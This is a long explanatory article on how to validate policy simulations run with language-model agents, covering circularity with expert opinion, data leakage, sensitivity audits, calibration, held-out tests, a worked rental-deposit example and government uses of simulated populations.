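Part of this agreement may come from shared definitions. The values questionnaire and the descriptions in the prompts are both based on Schwartz's theory. If a model is told that it values control over people and then asked whether it resembles somebody who wants control, its answer mostly repeats the prompt. The models have probably also learned from papers about the theory.

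In a stricter test, Yehudai and colleagues replaced the descriptions with a completed values questionnaire, so the models had to infer the values from the answers. The average correlation with the links between values and behaviour in humans fell from 0.59 to 0.42. The correlation hardly changed for four of the seven models but dropped below 0.2 for the other three. Some models can therefore infer roughly the right behaviour from a person's answers without a description of the value, which is better evidence than the first test provided.

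### When agents don't express their assigned values

In those questionnaires, the models had one value to express and a direct question to answer. In *The Failure Happens Before the Drift*, Atif, Saha and Choudhury (2026) tested whether agents express assigned values in conversation. They gave each of about 1,200 agents the background of a real World Values Survey respondent and a position on two scales, one from traditional to secular values and the other from concern with survival to concern with self-expression. The agents discussed topics such as the retirement age and limits on farmers' use of water in nearly 3,900 conversations, and another language model judged which values they expressed.

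By the strict standard, only 44% of the agents run by GPT-4o expressed their assigned values in their first two conversations. The figures were 45% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 32% for the smaller Gemma 4 E4B. Only 2% to 6% of agents drifted from where they had started in later conversations. Atif and colleagues treat these percentages as approximate, because which values a conversation expresses is partly a matter of opinion.

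This is a different fault from circularity. Circularity makes a simulation repeat the expert's verdict, while agents with the wrong values make it a simulation of the wrong people. Such a simulation can contradict the expert as easily as agree, but neither result is worth much. In the earlier example, the expert's verdict gave a probability of 0.80 that the fine was harmful. Suppose that badly expressed values reduce an independent simulation's accuracy from 70% to 60%:

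| Simulation | Probability of harm after agreement | Probability of harm after disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Independent, 70% accurate | 0.90 | 0.63 |
| Copies the expert half the time | 0.84 | 0.63 |
| Independent, 60% accurate | 0.86 | 0.73 |

Copying makes only the agents' agreement with the expert weaker evidence, while inaccuracy also weakens the evidence from their disagreement. The remedies differ too. A team can correct inaccurate agents by checking what they express and rewriting the prompts, but if it keeps rewriting until the agents confirm the expert's verdict, their agreement becomes circular.

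The two faults can also occur together, because an agent that doesn't express its assigned values has to express something else. When Atif and colleagues left out details such as age, religion and country in a test with 82 agents, the share of GPT-4o's agents that expressed their assigned values rose to 71%. With the details included, the model may have replaced a person's actual values with those it associates with people of that kind.

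A survey by the Pew Research Center supports the same conclusion. *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (Smith, 2026) reports that synthetic respondents tend to exaggerate the differences between demographic groups and make some opinions look nearly universal. If a simulation exaggerates how much poor people differ from everyone else, it may support a claim such as "the fine harms the poor more than other people" when there is little or no unequal harm, and so agree with a specialist who is wrong.

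### Predicting experiments that nobody had published

The best evidence that language models do more than recall old results comes from experiments whose results they could not have read. For *Large Language Models Can Predict the Results of Social Science Experiments* (2026), Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues collected 70 American survey experiments with 119,330 participants and had GPT-4 simulate how a representative sample would answer under each condition. The simulated differences between conditions correlated strongly with the 469 real effects. A 2024 version of the study, *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* by Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, reported a correlation of 0.85 overall and 0.90 for unpublished studies. In the 2026 version, the correlation remained high for studies that had not been published or posted by the time GPT-4's training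 text ended.

This rules out simple leakage as the main explanation. The model must have learned something general about how Americans respond to such questions. The result also supports claims about the direction of effects, the kind policy modellers usually make. It gives less support to claims about size, because the predictions consistently overestimated the effects. In a second collection of 15 very large studies with 606 effects, the correlations were lower but still comparable to those of expert forecasters.

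More recently, *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results* (Zhu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) extended this to groups. It simulated three experiments on foreign policy, including one on whether people take more risks when a choice is framed as a loss. In some versions people discussed the problem as equals, and in others they advised a leader. The simulated groups responded in the same direction as the human groups in five of six comparisons. Random guessing would get at least five right about 11% of the time. The human results were published in 2022, before GPT-4o's training text ended, so this study can't rule out leakage, unlike the larger one.

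Most of these successes concern the average effect of a message on everybody. Whether a fine harms poor people more than others is a question about an interaction, an effect that depends on who receives it. *The AI interviewer* cites a study in which GPT-4 repeated 154 psychology experiments and recovered 76% of the main effects but only 47% of the interactions. It also cites predictions of 276 field experiments in economics that were about 78% accurate. Field experiments are closer to real policies than survey questions are, but what a person does in the months after a fine may still be harder to predict than an answer on a screen.

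Accurate predictions also don't prove that a model is independent of the experts. Ashokkumar and colleagues found that GPT-4 was about as accurate as people's pooled forecasts, but the model and the forecasters might be wrong about the same experiments. If they are wrong about different ones, consulting both would help a lot.

As in the earlier calculations, a source that errs independently of the experts can add more evidence than a more accurate source that shares their errors. Researchers who already have forecasts from both people and models could measure this overlap by counting how often the two groups make the same mistakes.

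Modellers can also give agents information that the experts don't have. *Persona-prompted LLM agents achieve modest but genuine prediction* describes a project that built agents from two-hour interviews with 1,052 people. The agents reproduced these people's survey answers 85% as accurately as the people reproduced their own answers two weeks later. Agents built from interviews with people who have been fined for sleeping in the street might contradict the experts for reasons that no expert had thought of. But this approach is not yet dependable. Gupta (2026), in *AI agents not ready to replace humans in behavioral research*, reports on a newer study in which "digital twins" failed to replicate the views of the people they represented.

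## Which validation methods can break the circle?

Modellers most often validate a simulation by asking someone whether its output looks right. This catches absurd results, but the person they ask may hold the belief the simulation is meant to test. Other methods compare the output with facts, with altered versions of the model or with other people's models, and each removes some forms of dependence on the experts but not others.

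### What modellers do in practice

Heath, Hill and Ciarallo (2009), in *A Survey of Agent-Based Modeling Practices (January 1998 to July 2008)*, examined 279 agent-based models. They checked whether the modellers had validated each model's assumptions about how the real system works and whether they had validated its output. In 35% of the articles the modellers had validated both, in 36% only one, and in 29% neither. Social scientists had validated both in 28% of their articles. Of the validation that was done, 95% relied entirely on non-statistical methods such as expert opinion.

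Von Hoene, Von Hoene and colleagues (2025) reviewed 536 agent-based models of COVID-19 in *All Models Are Wrong, But Can They Be Useful?*. About 35% of the studies described some validation, and only 12 (2.2%) described a framework that covered verification, tuning to data, sensitivity analysis and validation. Modellers who said their work was useful for policy or for other researchers described validation more often, but still only 41% of the time.

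*Validation is the central challenge for generative social simulation* (Larooij and Törnberg, 2025) reviewed 35 studies that used LLM agents. Twenty-two relied mainly on subjective assessment for validation, and 15 used nothing else. *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* (Wu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) gives a more favourable picture, since 14 of its 21 studies included a comparison with data about people. But it selected papers that were highly cited or from leading conferences, and the much larger PIMMUR audit found such comparisons in only about a third of studies.

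Only nine of those 14 studies checked whether the agents varied as much as people do, and most of the nine found less variation. If every agent in a simulation of fines behaves like the average person, who complains but pays, the simulation can match average behaviour and still miss the few people whom the fine ruins.

### Experts who judge what they helped to build

Modellers call a simulation "face valid" if its output looks plausible to people who know the subject. Sometimes few other checks are possible. *A Hybrid Discrete-Event and Agent-Based Simulation Approach to Model Circular Supply Chains* (2026) simulates the reuse of surgical scissors in a system that does not exist yet, so there are no historical data to compare the simulation with. Industry experts helped develop and review the model's structure and assumptions. Experts in reprocessing and hospital supply then confirmed that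 its output matched their experience.

If the experts who advised the modellers, or colleagues who think like them, also judge the simulation, their approval mostly shows that the program matches the advice. A checklist in *On the reproducibility of discrete-event simulation studies in health research* (2025) assumes that outsiders with no stake in the study should judge face validity. Outsiders have no reason to defend the model, but they may still share its assumptions.

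A plausibility check can also turn into a rule that the experts must be right. *The Promotion Wall* (2025) simulates three policies for promoting engineering students to the next year. A script checked, among other things, that the "expected policy ordering" held for dropout rates. Such a check is harmless if it only confirms that a table matches the data behind it. But if a team expected the order before it ran the simulation and treats any other order as a malfunction, it will "fix" the results that could have shown its expectation was wrong.

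Some researchers have a language model judge whether the agents behave believably. Larooij and Törnberg call this obviously circular. They have little more confidence in untrained human judges, who have trouble telling machine-written text from human text.

Experts are more useful when they check the details of a simulation rather than its verdict. A social worker can say whether a shelter would admit a man with a dog at midnight. If the simulation gets this wrong, correcting it may shift the result in either direction, and the social worker needn't know which.

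### Changing the settings

In a sensitivity analysis, modellers vary the inputs and check whether the conclusion changes. *An Adaptive, Data-Integrated Agent-Based Modeling Framework for Explainable and Contestable Policy Design* (2025) names two standard techniques. Morris screening changes one input at a time from many starting points to find the inputs that matter with little computation. Sobol indices divide the variation in the output into shares due to each input and to combinations of inputs. Combinations can matter because, for example, a fine might drive people out of the city only when the shelters are full. A modeller who varied the fine with half-empty shelters would miss this effect.

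LLM agents add a new kind of input, which is how the prompt is written. Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, had agents play ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if they cooperate. They told every agent to be strategic and maximise its payoff, and varied only whether this description was laid out as a paragraph, a list or a table. Switching between two of these layouts changed GPT-5.2's cooperation rate by 76 percentage points and another model's by one point.

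Nobody could have guessed this, so Ye and colleagues want researchers to audit each claim on each model. Their audit covers the agents (for example, how the prompt presents their memories), the interactions between them, and the simulated system as a whole. A light audit is enough for a researcher who is only looking for ideas, while a claim about what a policy will do needs the most demanding one. Wu and colleagues found a check of this sort, at least a partial sensitivity analysis, in 20 of the 21 papers they reviewed, though nine varied only one factor.

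Such an audit removes dependence on an arbitrary number or phrase, but a circular result will usually pass it. For example, if the code takes money from the poorest agents, inequality rises at every setting and in every layout. A stable result can reflect either a fact or a fixed assumption. To tell which, the modellers have to vary the assumption that came from the experts and include values that the experts consider wrong.

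### Tuning to data, and counting the data twice

Some settings are unknown, such as the share of people who ignore a fine. Modellers can calibrate these settings, which means adjusting them until the output matches real records. This replaces an expert's guess with data, but it does not test the structure of the model. Heath and colleagues illustrate this with a simulation of bugs that wander about, eat and breed. A modeller decides that a bug's lifespan represents the time a customer waits in a queue, and adjusts the simulation until its output matches data from a real queue. The match may be excellent, but the model would still be a poor basis for managing a queue, because its rules describe how bugs behave.

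The philosopher John Worrall argues that evidence supports a theory only if scientists did not use it to build the theory. If they used a fact to fix an adjustable quantity, the fact supports that value, assuming the theory is right, but gives no further support to the theory itself. On his view, a model's match with the data used to tune it is not evidence for the model. Using the same data to tune a model and to confirm it is known as double counting.

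Katie Steele and Charlotte Werndl argued in a 2013 paper on climate models that, from a Bayesian point of view, the same data can legitimately both tune a model and confirm it. The data count in favour of a model if they were more probable under that model than under its rival. For an adjustable model, this probability is an average over all its settings, weighted by how plausible each setting was before the data were seen.

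Suppose the police fine ten people. One model assumes each person has a 50% chance of not paying. A second, more flexible model allows any chance between 0 and 100%, with all values equally plausible before tuning.

| Fines left unpaid | Probability under the fixed model | Flexible model, best setting | Flexible model, average over settings | Average divided by fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 of 10 | 0.117 | 0.267 | 0.091 | 0.78 |
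| 9 of 10 | 0.010 | 0.387 | 0.091 | 9.3 |

With seven unpaid fines, the data slightly favour the fixed model once the calculation allows for the fact that the other model could have been tuned to fit any number from zero to ten. Without that allowance, the tuned model appears better by more than two to one, so Worrall's suspicion of a good fit is justified here. With nine unpaid fines, the data favour the tuned model by a factor of nine, even though the modellers also used them for tuning, as Steele and Werndl would expect.

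The Bayesian answer is correct in principle, but it requires a team to list every setting it would have been willing to use and how plausible each one was. Few teams could do this after months of adjusting a program by hand, so Worrall's rule is safer for them. Neither view helps if the team tuned the program to match an opinion. The Barcelona modellers, for example, adjusted their agents until the behaviour looked typical, so the tuning used no data that could count as evidence.

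### Several patterns at once, and outcomes kept back

A wrong model can usually be tuned to match one fact, but matching many different facts with the same settings is harder. The ecologist Volker Grimm and colleagues based a method on this, pattern-oriented modelling, which they described in *Science* in 2005. One of their examples is a model of European beech forests, designed to reproduce the forest's layers and its patchwork of young and old areas. The model also matched real forests in the age of the canopy and the location of giant old trees, which its makers had not considered while building it.

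Tomašević, Cvetković and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Operational Validation of LLM-Agent Social Simulations*, compared a simulated online technology forum with the real one on several measures. They tuned the simulation with ten 30-day samples from the real forum and tested it against 30 others. The numbers of users and new posts matched well, but checking only the number of users would have missed that the simulated threads were too long and, on average, too hostile. The agents' opening posts were much more hostile than real ones and their replies were milder, a difference that the average concealed.

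The 30 test samples are held-out outcomes, real results that weren't used to build, tune or select the model, so tuning can't have produced a match with them. But they came from the same forum under the same rules, so they don't test the model's predictions about what would happen if the moderators banned insults. For a policy simulation, the most informative held-out outcome is the effect of a similar policy somewhere else.

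A match may also come from a part of the model that nobody doubted. A simulated city with a real street map will get many travel times right, even if its commuters respond unrealistically to a higher fare. A rigorous environment can therefore lend credibility to agents that nobody has validated, a risk that Taillandier, Zucker and colleagues (2026) call "physics washing" in *From the Fluency Fallacy to the Micro-to-Macro Validity Gap*, a review of 74 studies.

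For a language model, an outcome is held out only if the training text did not contain it. Wu and colleagues warn that removing names and dates from the prompt may not be enough, since the model can often still identify the event.

A held-out test also needs a comparison that shows how easy it was to pass. *Towards Simulating Social Media Users with LLMs* (Schwager, Münker et al., 2026) tested models on predicting how particular people would reply to a post. None of the 650 people in each test had contributed to the training data. Some models were given information about the person, while a control was given only the post. Without the control, a reader couldn't tell whether a good score came from that information or from the fact that most people reply to some posts, such as news of a bereavement, in much the same way.

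Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *What Does Matching a Human Intervention Effect Establish?*, applied an even simpler comparison to the American survey experiments whose results GPT-4 had predicted well. They counted a prediction as a match if, after allowing for uncertainty in both numbers, it lay within 0.2 standard deviations of the human effect. GPT-4 matched 58 of 156 effects. A simulation that always predicted no effect would have matched 72, because many of the human effects were small. Those 72 include 42 of GPT-4's 58 matches.

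The count of 58 is therefore no evidence that GPT-4 can predict how people respond. The other 16 matches are good evidence, though the study emphasizes a different number. They occurred where "no effect" was not a good enough answer, and a model whose answers didn't depend on the experiments would have produced only one or two of them by chance.

A simulation can also fail in the opposite way, by finding effects that people don't show. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) cites a comparison with 156 published studies in which language models reproduced up to 81% of the main effects, but also produced significant effects in up to 83% of the cases where the human result was not significant. These are the highest rates and may belong to different models. If one model had both rates, an effect in its output would be almost no evidence that people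 show that effect.

Hullman and colleagues favour correcting simulated answers with a smaller number of human ones. Suppose a team asks 200 people who have been fined whether they now sleep somewhere else, and 45% say yes. The language model, given the same 200 profiles, predicts yes for 58%, which is 13 points too high. If it then predicts yes for 60% of 10,000 further profiles, subtracting those 13 points gives a corrected estimate of 47%. The correction works even if the model reproduces all the specialists' prejudices, provided the 200 people are a fair sample of the whole group. But it works only for questions people can already answer, and nobody can report how they responded to a by-law that the city has not passed.

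### Rebuilding the model, and comparing it with others

A second team can write the program again from its published description. If the two programs give different results, one of them contains an error or the description left something out. Anzola, in *The Theory-Practice Gap in the Evaluation of Agent-Based Social Simulations*, argues that turning a concept into code is never just a technical matter, and would treat the link between concept and code as a question of validation. The second team will notice many of the choices made in writing the code because it has to make them itself.

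In 2003 Bruce Edmonds and David Hales reported that they had each rebuilt a well-known model in which agents help others who carry a similar "tag". The original seemed to show that cooperation can evolve even if agents never meet again. An agent helped anyone whose tag differed from its own by no more than a certain tolerance. Since the tolerance could not fall below zero, agents always had to help anyone with an identical tag. When Edmonds and Hales required the difference to be strictly smaller than the tolerance, most of the cooperation disappeared. The original modellers had apparently not noticed that much of their result depended on using "less than or equal" instead of "less than".

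Few models are rebuilt from their published descriptions. Only 16% of the articles surveyed by Heath and colleagues included directions to the complete model, and 41% of the COVID-19 studies shared their code. A rebuilt model also still depends on the original's assumptions. If the published description specifies that every fined person loses their job, a faithful second version will include the same rule.

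A bolder approach is to compare models that different people designed from scratch. The biologist Richard Levins defended this in 1966, writing that "our truth is the intersection of independent lies". He argued that all models of living populations are false in some respect, but that if several models with different simplifications lead to the same result, the result probably doesn't depend on any one model's simplifications.

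Steven Orzack and Elliott Sober argued in 1993 that agreement among models establishes their shared conclusion only if one of the models is known to be true. If all of them are false, the conclusion may be false too, and the models may agree because they share an assumption. In 2006, Michael Weisberg responded by proposing a deliberate search for what the models have in common. For example, many models of predators and prey imply that a poison that kills both will increase the proportion of prey. The models differ in detail, but in all of them the predators limit the prey population and depend on it for food. Weisberg concluded that wherever this structure exists and nothing else interferes, the poison will increase the proportion of prey. Biologists have to study a particular lake to find out whether the structure exists there.

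Jay Odenbaugh and Anna Alexandrova argued in 2011 that modellers seldom manage to vary all of their unrealistic assumptions, so agreement among their models can suggest a hypothesis but can't confirm it. Jaakko Kuorikoski, Aki Lehtinen and Caterina Marchionni replied that this expects too much of the method. They said that varying assumptions is meant to show that a conclusion doesn't come from simplifications adopted for convenience, not to prove the assumptions that remain.

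The reply succeeds on that modest reading, but it does little to help someone confirm a value classification. If three models of a city use different maps but share the assumption that the police collect the fines, their agreement shows that the result doesn't depend on which of those maps is used, but not whether the police actually collect the fines.

Jonah Schupbach has proposed that a second result adds support if it would probably have come out differently had some rival explanation of the first result been true. When a simulation agrees with the experts, the rival explanation is that it was bound to agree. Several tests can check this directly.

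### A housing rule on trial

Suppose a city wants to limit the deposit on a rented flat to one month's rent instead of three. Housing specialists classify the rule as promoting equal access to housing, because poor families rarely have three months' rent saved. The value measure is the number of low-income households that find a flat within a year.

There are 500 vacant flats, and 400 low-income households and 600 better-off households are looking for one. All the better-off households can pay the old deposit, but only 200 of the low-income ones can. If landlords choose at random among the 800 households that can pay, 500 × 200/800 = 125 low-income households find a flat.

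The team divides the work among three groups. The specialists write down their label and the direction of change they expect, then seal their answers. The coders receive the text of the by-law as "Rule 7" in a set of twelve, with data on rents, savings and landlords, but without the labels. A third group compares the results with the labels, using a threshold that everyone agreed on beforehand. This way, no one can adjust the code to change a verdict that looks wrong.

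The coders may still be able to guess what housing lawyers think, so the team tests this by asking them to guess the twelve hidden labels. Guessing at random would get about six right. If the coders get eleven, hiding the labels achieved very little. When a language model does the coding or plays the agents, the prompt must not reveal the answer either. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) reports an audit that checked that its prompts avoided words such as "gaming" and "exploitability", which would have revealed what the simulation was about.

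When a language model writes the programs, the team can also measure how much the label affects them. The team submits the same by-law 200 times. Half of the prompts add that specialists expect the rule to help low-income households, and the other half add that they expect it to harm them. Suppose the programs show an improvement in 88 of the first hundred cases and 41 of the second. The by-law was identical, so the label caused the difference of 47 percentage points. If the model either follows the label or ignores it, this difference is the copying rate for this route, 0.47. A team that finds such a rate should remove the labels and start again.

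Researchers can also shuffle the labels after the runs to test whether the agreement is better than chance. Suppose the specialists and the simulation each called six of the twelve rules helpful and six harmful, and they agree on ten. Of the 924 ways to assign the labels, 37 would agree at least as well, so chance alone would produce agreement this close 4% of the time. But this test can't detect circularity, because if the specialists and the coders relied on the same mistaken report, their agreement would also be far better than chance.

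A sham policy is a better test. The team writes a by-law that requires landlords to record deposits on a blue form, and describes it in the same hopeful language as the real rule. The number of low-income households with a flat should not change, apart from random variation. If it rises by 40, the procedure is responding to the hopeful description. Suppose the team tries twenty such by-laws and the changes lie between −9 and +11. A real rule that has no effect would produce a change below all twenty only about one time in 21.

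The coders, meanwhile, have found a survey of 200 landlords. A smaller deposit protects a landlord less against unpaid rent, and 70% said that they would respond by demanding proof of a higher income, which low-income households don't have. In the program, 350 flats therefore go to better-off households. The other 150 go at random to anyone who is still looking and can pay. The team then runs the rule with its direct effect, the smaller deposit, and its indirect effect, the landlords' response, switched on and off separately:

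| Tenants' deposit | Landlords demand proof of income | Low-income households that find a flat |
|---|---|---|
| Three months | No | 125 |
| One month | No | 200 |
| Three months | Yes | 67 |
| One month | Yes | 92 |

Under the full rule, 92 low-income households find a flat instead of 125, so the simulation contradicts the specialists. The table shows that the specialists were right about the direct effect, which on its own would help 75 more households, but the landlords' response outweighs it. If the coders had left out that response, the simulation would have confirmed the label by simple arithmetic.

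Another check is to reverse the direct effect and see whether the result reverses too. If the city raised the deposit until only 100 low-income households could pay it, and landlords chose at random, 71 would find a flat, so the number falls as it should. If a procedure reported an improvement for both the lower and the higher deposit, its results would depend on something other than the deposit.

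None of this proves the specialists wrong, because the result depends on the landlords. The rule does harm only if more than about 55% of them demand proof of income. The survey estimate is above that threshold, at 64% to 76% with the margin of error, but people don't always do what they say in surveys. If only half of the landlords who said they would demand proof did so, 158 low-income households would find a flat and the specialists would be right. The simulation has turned a disagreement about a label into a question about what landlords will do, which we can't answer by running it again.

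A registered prediction can break the circle. Suppose a neighbouring town is about to introduce the same limit. Before it does, the specialists publish their prediction that low-income households' share of new lettings will rise above its present 25%, and the modellers publish theirs that it will fall to about 18%. Neither side can then change its measure or its model to suit the outcome.

A test can validate a simulation only if a model that ignored the experimental information would probably fail it. In a registered study, Shao and colleagues tested whether Claude Sonnet 5.5 could reproduce two experiments in which people learned how many others support action on climate change. The model matched three of the four human effects on people's intentions, but a simulation that always predicted no effect would have matched all four. The researchers had also registered a stricter prediction,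 that people who had underestimated the support most would change their beliefs most. A model that didn't respond to the information would pass this test at most 2.5% of the time, and Sonnet passed it. Its simulated beliefs about what other people think moved in the right direction, but less than a fifth as far as human beliefs did, which the matches alone would not have shown.

A year later, 95 of the town's 500 new lettings (19%) have gone to low-income households, down from 25%. If there were also 500 lettings the year before, the fall is about 2.3 times its standard error, so chance is an unlikely explanation. A general housing shortage could still be responsible, so the team has to compare the town with similar towns that kept the old deposit. If the share there stayed at 25%, the specialists have good reason to change their minds about the rule.

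They may then propose banning landlords from demanding proof of income as well. The second row of the table suggests that 200 low-income households would find a flat under the new version. But that figure depends on every landlord obeying the ban, so the specialists and the modellers would also have to register a prediction about whether landlords will obey.

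## What should a public body ask before relying on an AI-run policy simulation?

A registered prediction takes a year to check and needs a neighbouring town that is willing to go first. Suppliers of simulated populations promise faster results. Artificial Societies, for example, offers networks of 200 to 3,500 AI personas and delivers their reactions to a policy position within 24 hours. Whether a public body should rely on such a result depends on what the result will be used for, because a tool that is good enough to start a discussion may be much too weak to justify a fine.

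### Who uses simulated populations?

GovTech's *Before It Goes Public* (September 2026) describes Echo, a Singapore government app for testing draft announcements. An officer pastes in a draft, and AI personas based on transcripts of real focus groups respond to it. The team tried it on a plan to spend two billion dollars helping employers raise low wages. A persona of a small-business owner complained about costs. Another, a "critical intellectual", asked what would change once the three years of funding ended, a question about the policy rather than its wording. GovTech stresses that the personas don't represent public opinion, and says officers should use them to prepare better focus groups rather than to hold fewer.

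Elsewhere, little is publicly documented. eWEEK's *The Quiet Rise of Synthetic Public Opinion in Government* (2025) reports that governments increasingly use AI to anticipate reactions to their policies, but names no agency. *Simulating Policy Reaction Using Correlix Models*, from the vendor DataDiggers, describes 12 policy simulations for an unnamed Central European government agency. The client says the results matched its real polls "better than we expected", but outsiders cannot check this. Artificial Societies sells to government-affairs teams that want to know how lawmakers and regulators will react, so officials may be the people being simulated rather than the customers.

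Li, Das and Shirado (2025) wrote in *What Makes LLM Agent Simulations Useful for Policy Practice?* that they knew of no policymakers who had taken up simulations with LLM agents. Echo is a later exception, and there may be others that are not public. But none of these sources documents a government adopting or dropping a law because of what LLM agents did in a simulation.

Other government tools sound similar but do different jobs. *What are the most impactful use cases for AI in policymaking?* (Policy Atlas and Kanders, 2026) describes a tool that 40 people at Britain's Department of Health and Social Care have tried. It finds and summarises published evidence but doesn't simulate anybody. Governments use the "digital twins" that Deloitte describes to compare investments or emergency plans, but these represent physical systems.

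Polling companies publish more about accuracy, though mostly about opinions. YouGov compared AI twins with the panel members they represent. According to a summary of its announcement, a twin's answer was within one point of the person's on a five-point scale 90% of the time, and identical 58% of the time. The 90% figure is less impressive than it looks, because a program that always chose the middle would be within one point 60% of the time if people's answers were spread evenly over the scale. Twins built only from profile data were within one point 78% of the time. Marlar and Ritter's *Gallup Begins Research on Simulated Responses* describes a partnership with the AI company Simile, whose method Gallup is validating independently.

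The Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, is developing a more demanding test. It gives a model a group's demographic details and earlier answers, then asks it to predict how the group's answers to a new question will be distributed. This shows whether the model's predictions preserve minority views. However, eWEEK notes that there is no agreed standard for how close the match must be. Even a twin that shares a person's opinion about a fine may respond to the fine differently from that person.

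Some consultants do try to predict behaviour. In *LLM Powered Social Digital Twins*, a paper from the consultancy PwC, Koaik, Gupta and Sheikh (2026) simulated how people responded to pandemic policies. For a period they had not used for tuning, their error was 20.7% lower than a standard machine-learning method's. But leakage could explain some of this improvement, since people have written a great deal about the pandemic.

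### A simulation of vaccine hesitancy

In *Can A Society of Generative Agents Simulate Human Behavior*, Hou, Du and colleagues (2025) compared payments, community ambassadors and mandates, each in a weak and a strong version, such as payments of $10 and $50. They created 100 LLM agents with characteristics drawn from an American survey on COVID-19 vaccines. In each simulated week, the agents read news, the current policy and one another's posts, and then wrote a post of their own. They were also asked whether they would get vaccinated, and gave probabilities for four answers from "definitely not" to "definitely".

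The agents' initial attitudes didn't match those of real people, so the researchers adjusted the probabilities with a "temperature" T:

new probability of an answer = (old probability)^(1/T) / sum of (old probability)^(1/T) over all four answers

Suppose an agent gives the two hesitant answers 10% each and the two willing ones 35% and 45%. At a temperature of 2, its probability of a hesitant answer rises from 20% to 33%. For each language model, the researchers chose the temperature that brought hesitancy closest to 45%, the real figure at the start. The match therefore shows only that the tuning worked. They also prompted agents to be stubborn when necessary, because safety-trained models are too easily persuaded to accept vaccines. That is understandable, but a simulation of vaccine policy should help to find out how easily people change their minds.

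Next, the researchers checked whether each model met their expectation that strong policies would reduce hesitancy more than weak ones, and dropped three models that showed the opposite. This is a reasonable way to find a model that doesn't work. But they then compared the remaining models' rankings of the six policies with a ranking by 18 university researchers, and dropping the three models had already made agreement more likely.

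The best model, Llama 3.1, had a Kendall correlation of 0.733 with the experts' ranking, on a scale where 1 means the same order and −1 the reverse. A random ranking would do at least that well 2.8% of the time. If the experts also preferred the strong version of each policy, a random ranking that put every strong version above its weak one would do at least that well between 9% and 22% of the time, depending on the experts' exact order. The experts also answered a broader question, considering whether each policy was feasible and acceptable as well as what it would achieve.

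To compare their simulation with reality, Hou and colleagues ran Llama 3.1 for 35 simulated weeks under each of several strong policies. The closest curve differed from the survey's record of hesitancy by an average of 2.82 percentage points. But American authorities usually applied several policies at once, while each simulated curve had only one, so a good match doesn't show that the simulated policy had the right effect. To show that, the researchers would have needed to compare the simulation with a measured effect, such as the result of a trial that offered $50 to some people and nothing to others. The study doesn't include such a comparison, and Hou and colleagues say it isn't meant as definitive policy guidance.

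### A benchmark that rewards agreement

A public body might ask a supplier for a score on a standard test instead. *PolicySimEval* (Kang, Han and colleagues, 2025) is one such test, with 20 complete policy scenarios, 65 narrower tasks and 200 automatically generated ones. The best system had a "coverage rate" of 24.5% on the complete scenarios, but it ran on a 2024 version of GPT-4o, so the score is weak evidence about current models.

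The coverage rate measures how closely the wording of the system's answer resembles a reference text, so it also doesn't show that the system solved a quarter of the problems. If the reference is "the fine will increase inequality", the answer "the fine will not increase inequality" contains every word of it but contradicts it. The answer "poorer residents end up further behind" has no words in common with the reference, even though it agrees.

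Other measures count how many of the reference answer's arguments the system repeats, compare its text with a statement of ethical standards, and calculate how far its results are from "ideal outcomes". Domain experts wrote the reference answers. If they overlooked how landlords respond to a limit on deposits, a system that included this response would gain no points and might lose some for reaching a different outcome.

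A high score could be useful to an office that wants a first draft of a conventional analysis, but it would not be independent evidence that the conventional analysis is right. The benchmark needs care even as a measure of agreement. Its formula for "behavior consistency" calculates an error, so lower values should be better, but Kang and colleagues treat higher values as better.

### Planning an evacuation

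From May 2024 to August 2025, Li and colleagues worked with the emergency planners of an American university. They first simulated 100 agents spreading rumours online during a lockdown. The planners were interested in rumours but didn't trust the simulation, because they had no way to compare it with what people had written in private channels during real emergencies. The team therefore switched to simulating a stadium evacuation during the graduation ceremony, which takes place every year and which anyone can watch.

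The planners kept noticing things the simulation left out. When all the agents walked at the same speed, one planner asked about people with disabilities, who might need an exit with a ramp. Nobody had mentioned this in the earlier interviews. At the real ceremony in May 2025, the researchers saw that more than half of the crowd were family and friends, and that congestion was worst where students went to find them. The simulation had included only students, so the researchers added families and expanded it to 13,000 agents. GPT-4.1 made the agents' decisions and wrote their messages, while hand-written rules moved them around the stadium.

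The planners then judged that the simulation matched an ordinary ceremony, including the 20 minutes it takes for the stadium to empty. This made them confident enough to simulate emergencies. Their own first idea, to move the volunteers who direct the crowd, made little difference. Opening an unused exit in the north-west corner cut the time it took 80% of the agents to leave by 23%. One planner suggested another exit behind the stage, but it was less effective in the simulation, so the team dropped it.

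The planners adopted proposals to train volunteers to guide distant groups as well as nearby ones and to use different procedures for different emergencies. The proposal for a new exit went to a formal feasibility review. Li and colleagues conclude that the simulation became useful because they developed it with people who knew the stadium and had the authority to change procedures. They don't present it as a forecast.

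That modesty is justified because the researchers had used the May ceremony to correct the simulation, so the match with an ordinary ceremony was not a fresh test. The match is also weak evidence of how people behave when they are afraid. Li and colleagues did not test whether the new procedures make anyone safer. Still, even if the 23% figure is wrong, the simulation was useful because it did not support the planners' first idea and it drew out knowledge that interviews had missed.

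### How much evidence does each use need?

The planners used one simulation in several ways, and each way needs different evidence:

| Use | What the public body needs to know | Harm from circularity |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting discussion | Whether the agents raise questions worth asking | Small, as long as nobody reports the agents' reactions as findings |
| Finding overlooked side effects | Whether a suggested effect could happen in reality | Small for effects that appear, serious if officials take silence as reassurance |
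| Ranking options | Whether the simulation's errors favour some options over others | Serious |
| Forecasting the size of an effect | How close earlier forecasts came to measured effects | Serious |

Circularity can help in a discussion, because planners who see their own assumptions acted out in a simulation can object to them, as they did when every agent walked at the same speed. It does harm when somebody counts the agents as people. The news outlet Axios, for instance, cited "findings" about trust in doctors and nurses that turned out to come from simulated respondents, as Shane Pereira and Elvin Xing recount in a commentary for the Lee Kuan Yew School of Public Policy.

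Officials can investigate the side effects that a simulation suggests. If simulated landlords respond to a limit on deposits by demanding proof of income, an official can phone some landlords and ask whether they would do the same. If they would not, the official will have lost an afternoon. But if the modellers and the officials have both forgotten about landlords, the simulation will not show this problem, and the absence of the problem from the results is no evidence that the policy is safe.

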